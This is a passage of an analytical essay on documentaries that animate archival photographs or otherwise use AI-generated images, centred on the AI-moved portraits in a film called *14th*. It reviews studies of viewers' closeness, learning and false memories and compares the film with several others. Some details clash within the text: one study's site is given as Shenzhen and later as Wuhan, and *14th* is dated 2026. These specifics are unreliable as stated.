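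The eeriness comes partly from flaws in particular clips, such as clumsy loops, and better software should reduce it. But some of Castillo's unease about the montage, which she disliked, probably comes from knowing that these people are dead and never made the gestures, and smoother animation would not change that.

Eeriness doesn't disprove DuVernay's claim either, because people can feel both closer to something and more disturbed by it. In *Mirroring the Past*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 36 people in Shenzhen watch two AI-made videos about the Wubeiling culture, which flourished there over 3,000 years ago. The narrator had the viewer's own face and voice in one video and was a stranger in the other. Viewers rated how close they felt to the ancient people on a standard scale of overlapping circles, and the median was 4 with their own face and 2.5 with the stranger's. Their own face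 also seemed clearly eerier to them, and one participant found it weird to see "a familiar yet strange me doing things I have never done". A critic who shuddered at *14th* could likewise have felt closer to its sitters.

### Whether viewers learn more

The same experiment gives reason to doubt that feeling closer helps people learn. After each video, Gong and colleagues quizzed people on its contents. People averaged 63.5 after watching the stranger and 56.4 after watching themselves. Several said in interviews that they had been staring at the narrator. One said, "I remember the visuals, but I don't remember what it actually talked about."

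The study undercuts the assumption that viewers who feel closer to the past learn more about it, but it doesn't show that the montage makes viewers of *14th* learn less. Seeing your own face on screen is very distracting, so a stranger's blink should do less harm. The study was also small, and the quiz came straight after the video, before any benefit from extra interest had time to show.

Older research on teaching suggests the same. In "Instructional animation versus static pictures" (2007), Tim Höffler and Detlev Leutner pooled 26 studies and found that animations improved learning by about 0.37 standard deviations on average. Animations helped when their movement showed the thing to be learned, such as how a pump works or how to tie a knot, but not when the movement was merely decorative. By this research, an animated laugh in a school photograph would count as decorative, because it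 doesn't explain anything about citizenship or equal protection.

DuVernay could answer that she wanted to make people care, and that people who care will go on to read about the history. This is plausible, and the Wuhan students who felt a stronger connection were also more willing to share the pictures online. But being willing to share pictures doesn't show that someone will read about the history, and sharing spreads the altered pictures along with the interest.

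### What viewers come to believe

The third meaning of "closer", accuracy, has the least evidence. The most relevant experiment is in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether AI versions of a picture can change people's memory of the original. One of the researchers, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, had earlier shown that a leading question can change what a witness remembers.

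Two hundred Americans looked at 24 ordinary photographs for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Next they saw a second set, which the researchers labelled as AI-enhanced. Each person was in one of four groups of 50. One group saw the same photographs again, and another saw copies that AI had edited, for example by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. The third group saw five-second videos that AI had made from the original photographs, and the fourth saw videos made from the edited ones. Everyone then answered questions about the originals, such as whether a bride had been smiling. Twelve of the questions were about details that the editing had changed.

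| What people saw the second time | False memories out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The same photographs | 2.27 |
| Videos of the untouched photographs | 2.84 |
| Edited photographs | 3.77 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 4.64 |

Editing pictures clearly planted false memories, and turning the edited pictures into videos brought the number of false memories to about twice the baseline. People were also more confident in those false memories. The animations in *14th* most resemble the second row, where the figure rose by about half a question. The researchers do not report that rise as statistically significant. A rough calculation from their averages and spreads puts the true difference between −0.2 and 1.3 questions, so movement alone might have no effect or almost as much as editing.

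The experiment's questions are a poor fit for *14th*. They covered details that AI had edited for the other groups, and nobody asked people who had watched an unedited photograph start moving whether they remembered the person laughing, although a laugh is what the film adds. Making a sitter smile is, in effect, editing their expression, and edits to people produced the most false memories in this experiment, in 45% of answers after the edited videos compared with 19% at baseline.

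The participants had seen the originals minutes before the AI versions, so they had real memories that could contradict what the AI versions showed. A viewer of *14th* who first sees a schoolgirl from the 1870s in the montage has no earlier memory of her to distort. Pataranutaporn and colleagues would not call the resulting error a false memory, since the viewer would correctly remember what was on screen but be wrong about the girl. This kind of error could well be more common, because the viewer has no memory that contradicts it. However, a film shows dozens of faces in a hundred minutes, and most viewers will have forgotten hers by the end of the day.

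### How to test DuVernay's claim

The evidence so far comes from students in Wuhan and edited wedding pictures, but researchers could test the question on the film itself. The production has the original photographs and the animated shots, so an editor could cut four versions of the same ten-minute sequence with identical narration and music. The first would show the photographs still, with slow pans, the second would add only the depth effect, the third would use the animation as released, and the fourth would use that animation with a caption stating that a model added the movement. Researchers would assign viewers to the versions at random and would not mention AI beforehand.

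To measure feeling, they could reuse the Wuhan questionnaire but report the statement about sensing the sitter's emotions separately. They could also add a measure of presence like the one in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026), where people rate statements such as "I felt like I was actually there in the environment of the images". A quiz on the narration would be enough to measure learning, if given straight afterwards and again a week later, when the novelty of the moving faces has worn off.

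Questions that test accuracy need more thought. One could show a sitter's original portrait beside a copy with a smile painted in, and ask which one the photographer took. Another could ask whether the girl in the school photograph laughed that day, with the choices "yes", "no" and "nobody knows". The correct answer is "nobody knows", and people who saw only the still picture should find it easily.

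The number of viewers depends on how small an effect the researchers want to catch. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, a common rule of thumb is

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The first Wuhan experiment found a *d* of about 0.57 for feeling, which calls for about 50 people in each group. The possible effect of plain animation on memory was nearer 0.3, which calls for about 180, or 720 for all four versions. They should be American adults of all ages, with enough Black viewers to analyse separately, since DuVernay made the film partly about their ancestors.

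DuVernay would be fully right that movement brings viewers closer to the past if those who saw the animation felt closer, did as well on the quiz as the others, and answered "nobody knows" as often. But if they felt closer mainly because they were sure the girl was happy, they would have grown closer to a guess about her generated by the software.

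## Other documentaries that use generated images

DuVernay is one of many documentary directors who now use generated images. Comparing her choice with theirs helps separate critics' objections to AI in general from their objections to her montage.

Monica Castillo's October essay for The A.V. Club uses "AI documentary" for films made with AI-generated images, while *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) uses it for films about the technology. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, features interviews with AI executives, researchers and critics about the risks, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* traces links between AI and eugenics, according to Documentary magazine's *The Synthesis*.

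A few documentaries are both made with AI and about it. Adam Bhala Lough could not get an interview with the head of OpenAI for *Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2025), so he worked with deepfakers in India and spent much of the film talking to a chatbot called SamBot. By summer 2026, every major festival that year had shown at least one documentary made with AI or about it, as anlen and Cizek (2026) noted in *9 Red Flags to Look For in AI Documentaries in 2026*.

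The table covers only films made with AI.

| Film | What is synthetic | Effect on real people | Reason | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *14th* (2026) | Depth in stills, movement in photographs | Gives dead sitters new gestures | To bring viewers closer to the period | In interviews; nobody has reported a label | Critics who discuss it dislike it |
| *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) | Witnesses' faces | Hides living people, with their agreement | To protect them | At the start of the film | Praise |
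| *Orwell: 2+2=5* (2025) | A music video and other material | None that the director describes | To mock manipulated language | Yes, by the director's account | Audiences laugh, as he hoped |
| *John Lennon: The Last Interview* (2026) | About a tenth of the visuals | No deepfakes, but some stretched photographs | To illustrate abstract talk | In the press, before the premiere | Mostly hostile to the AI |
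| *Musk* (2026) | A talking avatar and its voice | Simulates a living man who refused to take part | To stage the interview he refused | In a voiceover early in the film | Divided |
| *The End of Times* (2026) | Distortions and intruders in family videos | Puts relatives in invented scenes | To question memory and progress | In interviews | A prize and a "must-see" |
| *Vincent Price: What Keeps Us Alive* (2026) | Theatres, towns, beaches, backstages | Leaves the actor's own image alone | Apparently to add movement | Not reported | Castillo dislikes it |

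### Borrowed faces in Welcome to Chechnya

David France's *Welcome to Chechnya* follows activists who smuggle gay, lesbian and transgender people out of Chechnya, where the authorities were detaining and torturing them. Castillo counts it among the first major uses of machine learning in a documentary. The Chechen police could have hunted down the people on screen if they had recognised them, so France's team replaced their faces with those of activists in the United States. The team filmed these volunteers from many angles and trained software to fit each volunteer's face to a witness's movements, so the expressions on screen are the witness's own.

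France deliberately replaced the witnesses' faces but kept their behaviour, which was the evidence he needed. The montage in *14th* does the reverse, keeping the face and inventing the movement. France's shots pass Kendall Walton's test because if a witness had burst out laughing, the borrowed face would have laughed too. The montage fails the test because its movement is invented.

France also told his audience, in a title near the start, that the film digitally disguises people who are fleeing for their lives. A slight softness around the faces makes the disguise noticeable. Later, when one of the men, Maxim Lapunov, decides to go public, the borrowed face dissolves into his own, and viewers can see what the software had changed.

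"Trading Faces" (2020), a study by Christopher Welker and colleagues that France helped with, found that complete AI face doubles avoided the eerie effect known as the uncanny valley. Real movement may be part of the reason, though the study did not test old photographs. The Academy shortlisted the film for visual effects, which is rare for a documentary. So critics can accept software that changes a real person's face, at least when that person is alive, agrees to it and needs it. The people in a school photograph from the 1870s meet none of these conditions.

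### Images that few people would take for a record

Raoul Peck's *Orwell: 2+2=5* is about George Orwell and his warnings that rulers can hold power by emptying words of meaning. Peck described his use of AI to anlen and Cizek in *Raoul Peck on Using AI to Critique Authoritarianism in ‘Orwell’*. He asked a Belgian film-maker, Vincent Lannoo, to experiment with the tools, and after several months Lannoo sent back many clips. Peck did not want to use them. The software could not produce the same face twice, so the shots lacked the continuity a film needs. He and Lannoo then made a music video with AI, including its words and music, and cut it together with real clips of Donald Trump.

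Peck wanted viewers to go from the generated images to the real ones and feel that reality "could have been AI". This risks making viewers doubt genuine footage, a danger the Archival Producers Alliance warned of, but Peck wants Trump's real remarks to seem absurd. The joke works only if viewers know that Trump made them. Peck says he was careful to be transparent wherever he used AI, in image, sound or editing, and that audiences laugh at the AI parts. He thinks ridicule is the best response to authoritarian language. Viewers who laugh at a generated music video have probably understood what it is, but it is harder to be sure of that when viewers are moved by a generated smile.

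Steven Soderbergh's documentary *John Lennon: The Last Interview* is about a conversation that Lennon and Yoko Ono had with a San Francisco radio crew in their New York home on December 8, 1980, hours before a gunman killed Lennon. The conversation lasted two hours and 45 minutes, and nobody filmed it, so Soderbergh covered most of it with more than 1,000 photographs and clips. For the more philosophical passages, he generated images with software from Meta, which also helped pay for the film. The Next Web's *Soderbergh used Meta’s AI in his Lennon documentary. Critics hated it* puts the generated images at about 10% of the visuals, or a little under ten minutes of a 97-minute film. They include circles of light, a black rose that turns into a choreographed pattern, and lovers caressing beside swirls of paint, but no deepfakes of Lennon.

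Not all the images are abstract, however. The A.V. Club's *Ruin a Beatles documentary with AI?* (2026) describes Neolithic warriors built like bodybuilders, people walking on water, and a recreation of Lennon's visit to Ono's exhibition, where he climbed a ladder and read the word "Yes" on the ceiling. In that recreation, "mushy imagery" stretches out archival photographs. This scene is much closer to *14th* than the circles of light are, because it adds invented material to photographs of a real event.

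Soderbergh's test for using AI is that it must be both the only way and the best way to get what he wants to see. DuVernay's montage does badly on this test if the goal was to show what the sitters looked like, but better if it was to see them move. The result therefore depends heavily on how a director states the goal. Soderbergh could have played Lennon's voice over a still photograph, but he thought he wouldn't be doing his job unless he found a way to follow the conversation visually.

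Soderbergh announced the use of Meta's software months before the Cannes premiere in May 2026 and calls himself "my own whistle blower". Critics at Cannes still overwhelmingly disliked the AI sequences, and Variety called them the weakest part of the film, but the disclosure spared Soderbergh the kind of argument that followed *Roadrunner*. If DuVernay had labelled every animated photograph, Searles and Castillo would probably still have disliked the montage, but they would have had one less objection.

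### An avatar of a man who refused to take part

DuVernay stressed that she had not made an avatar of anyone or imitated a voice. Alex Gibney did both in *Musk*, a documentary of nearly four hours about Elon Musk, who would not be interviewed. Gibney simulates an interview using a computer-generated figure and an AI voice that repeat Musk's real statements (Bahr, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair and Alex Gibney on AI*). The film-makers consulted lawyers before going too far with the idea. Gibney called the approach deliberately ironic because Musk has suggested that we all live in a simulation.

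Unlike the sitters in *14th*, Gibney's avatar speaks at length, but anyone can look up the source of its words. *‘Musk’s AI-Generated, Talking Elon Musk is an Abomination* (Mancini, 2026) describes a database of everything Musk has said or written in public, so the avatar may be reading out some posts that Musk only typed. Gibney explains the method in a voiceover early in the film, but Mancini still had to infer that the avatar sticks to genuine quotations.

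Critics disagree about whether it works. Klion (2026), in *Watching “Musk” Feels Like Being Trapped in a Simulation*, credits Gibney with capturing the video-game unreality around Musk. Gault (2026), in *The AI in ‘Musk’ Is Cringe*, says the avatar and pointless game sequences weigh the film down. Mancini's objection is the most useful for judging *14th* because it concerns accuracy. The avatar is thinner than Musk, with a firmer jaw and more even skin, and it wears a motorcycle jacket. Its words may be genuine, but its looks flatter him. A generated smile could likewise give a false impression of a real person, even if it is labelled.

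Neither Musk nor DuVernay's sitters consented, but Musk is in a far better position to object. He is alive, he owns a large social network, and viewers can compare the avatar with thousands of hours of real footage. Synthetic likenesses can do serious harm. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and appears in the documentary, is suing his AI company, alleging that its Grok chatbot let users make sexually exploitative deepfakes of her.

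### A family's own tapes

The Colombian film *The End of Times* also alters old pictures of ordinary people, in this case relatives of one of its directors, Juan David Cárdenas. His aunt, who filmed everything at family parties, lent him her cassettes, and he and his co-director, Bibiana Rojas Gómez, spent many months going through more than 70 hours of video. They built a story around it in which a narrator called Salome looks for the causes of her mother's depression. Business Doc Europe's *Venice Critics Week* reports that the directors gave "absurd prompts" to the AI to disrupt the flow of images. Pictures break up, and Kurt Cobain and Margaret Thatcher appear in the family's world. A still in Documentary magazine's *‘The End of Times’ Filmmakers on AI and Breaking the Audience Contract* (2026) shows a large group in three rows, with a blue box around each figure labelled "person" and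 a number.

Cárdenas says his relatives can't wait to see the film. That doesn't prove that each of them approved every shot, but he can ask them, and they can complain to him directly. DuVernay's team had no such relationship with its sitters and may not know their names.

The film misleads its audience, though mostly without AI. Salome is partly fictional, and Cárdenas calls the suggestion that the tapes were about to be thrown out "pure fiction". A generated image can be less deceptive than an ordinary voiceover if it is strange enough. Few viewers will believe that Thatcher came to a Colombian family party, but many could believe in Salome, whom the directors invented with a script and a voice.

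*El fin de los tiempos* won a prize at Critics' Week in Venice, according to El Colombiano's *El fin de los tiempos, el documental colombiano premiado* (2026), and van de Klashorst's *Venice 2026 review* (2026) calls it a must-see for anyone interested in art and AI. Reviewers of *14th* therefore weren't bound to reject AI applied to old pictures. Cárdenas says the directors wanted to "break the promise of perfection", so a glitch in their film looks like part of the argument, while a clumsy loop in *14th* looks like a mistake.

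### Why Castillo pairs the Price film with 14th

TCM's *Vincent Price* (2026) lists *Vincent Price: What Keeps Us Alive* as a 94-minute biography of the horror actor, directed by Matthew Miele. In her essay for The A.V. Club, Castillo praises its interviews with Price's children and with admirers such as Tim Burton and John Waters. She notes that Miele uses AI to add artificial movement to the "world" around the old pictures and clips but, unlike DuVernay, does not reanimate his subject. The film keeps cutting to generated theatres, hometowns, beaches and backstages, which do not match one another in quality or colour.

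She pairs the films because both directors seem not to trust their archives. In her view, the photographs and clips are interesting enough to hold a viewer's attention, but both directors add movement to them anyway. She concludes that they must assume people will look away when nothing on the screen moves, and that this assumption is condescending to the audience.

Castillo's inference about motive is the weak part of the argument. DuVernay gave a different reason, closeness to the period, and a director can add movement because she likes how it looks, without thinking viewers are stupid. The argument works better as a description of the effect. In the Vincent Price film, clips of his movies play on screens in empty generated theatres, which makes them look small. If a clip takes up a third of the frame's width and a third of its height, it fills only one-ninth of the picture, and the generated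 theatre fills the rest.

DuVernay and Miele both blend generated material into the archive so that it looks as if it belongs there, a further similarity that Castillo doesn't point out. By contrast, Peck's music video and Gibney's avatar are plainly artificial, and Cárdenas and Gómez wanted their glitches to show. Viewers have more trouble telling what is real in films like DuVernay's and Miele's, so they need labels more.

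The two films differ most in how they depict people. The essay's title, *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest*, fits *14th* much better than the Price film, whose subject keeps his own face, voice and gestures. The objections about consent therefore apply little to Miele's film. It resembles the layered stills in *14th*, though Miele generates whole buildings instead of narrow strips of background. Price grew up in St. Louis, and a generated street that passes for his hometown can still mislead viewers about a real place, in ways a historian could check.

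DuVernay also had a better reason than Miele for wanting movement. Price made dozens of films and many television appearances, so Miele had plenty of real footage of him, while none exists of the Black schoolchildren and club members of the 1870s. But the lack of footage also makes a false gesture harder to correct, whereas a fake theatre won't make anyone forget how Price really moved.

### Who loses work, and who saves money

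Castillo's point that actors could have staged the club and school scenes is partly about labour, but some producers say that AI lets them make things nobody would have paid for otherwise. In early 2026, Darren Aronofsky's AI studio, Primordial Soup, and Time magazine released the first episodes of *On This Day... 1776*, a series of short videos about the American Revolution with photorealistic avatars of George Washington and others. Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026) quotes Ben Bitonti, the president of Time Studios, as saying the project was "not replacing craft but expanding what's possible". The production still hired union actors for the voices. At Cannes in May, Aronofsky dismissed the threat of being replaced and said AI might make telling stories easier, according to TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes* (2026).

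Whether AI took work from anyone depends on what the director would have done without it. If DuVernay would have hired actors, some actors and a costume department lost a few days' pay. If she would have shown the plain photographs, nobody lost anything, and whoever ran the software gained some work. Castillo would have accepted either, so her labour argument applies only to the first. Aronofsky's defenders must assume a third possibility, that the work would never have existed without AI. That is believable for a year of short videos about 1776 but not for *14th*, which Netflix backed and which consists mainly of interviews and archive material.

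The Lennon film is a harder case. Slashdot's *Steven Soderbergh Defends AI Use in His New Documentary about John Lennon* quotes Soderbergh telling the Associated Press that the production "ran out of time and money" before Meta stepped in. He also said that conventional effects would have been too expensive, and that AI cannot do "most jobs that matter" in film-making. The A.V. Club's review argues that his method erases "an army of collaborators". Both can be right, since Soderbergh couldn't afford animators but Meta's money could have paid for some. Meta had an obvious interest in instead funding a film that showed off its software.

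Producers might be tempted to generate images because staging them can cost far more. Hiring 30 background actors for a school photograph at the union film rate of $224 a day would cost $6,720, before costumes, a crew, a room and a tutor for the children. In September 2025, Google charged developers $0.40 a second for its video model Veo 3, so fifty attempts at a four-second shot would cost about $80. This comparison overstates the saving, because someone has to write the prompts, check thirty faces for errors and choose a version, and that person's wages would soon exceed $80. Panning slowly across the original photograph would cost less than staging or generating a new one.

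Most published figures are about dramas. Jon Erwin told TheWrap that his biblical series *The Old Stories: Moses* took half the usual time and budget with AI, and that the first episode took three months instead of six. Erwin also teaches other producers to use software he developed, so he has a reason to give a favourable estimate. Ted Sarandos of Netflix told investors in July 2025 that AI had helped produce a shot of a collapsing building in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than ordinary effects, and that the show could not have afforded the shot otherwise. This is the best evidence that AI sometimes adds work, though it also comes from a company that profits from the savings.

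Netflix told investors it had used generative AI in 300 projects. The total provides little information about documentaries or jobs, because a project could count even if software made only one background or sketches that viewers never saw.

Few figures on jobs in documentary and archive work are available from 2025 and 2026. The best-known forecast for the wider industry dates from January 2024, when the consultancy CVL Economics estimated from a survey of 300 executives that AI would disrupt about 204,000 US entertainment jobs within three years. That period is nearly over, but the estimate reflects what executives expected, not actual job losses. Archive researchers worry in particular that a director who generates an old-looking picture won't need them to find a real one. *14th* did not replace researchers in this way, because DuVernay's team found the photographs before software animated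 them.

Directors with hardly any money have the strongest case for cheap tools. Cárdenas and Gómez applied several times for Colombian film funding and "didn't get a cent". Veatch, who paid for *Ghost in the Machine* herself and began it with a webcam, told Documentary magazine that meeting the style guidelines of Netflix, Showtime and HBO costs at least $1 million. If AI could give a film like hers the polish that streaming services demand, it might let in directors who are now shut out. DuVernay did not face that barrier, since she already had a Netflix film and an Oscar nomination.

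Neither DuVernay nor Netflix has published a budget for the animation in *14th*, so Castillo's charge of "cheaping out" is a guess about why the production chose AI over actors. The animation must have cost more than showing the photographs as they were.
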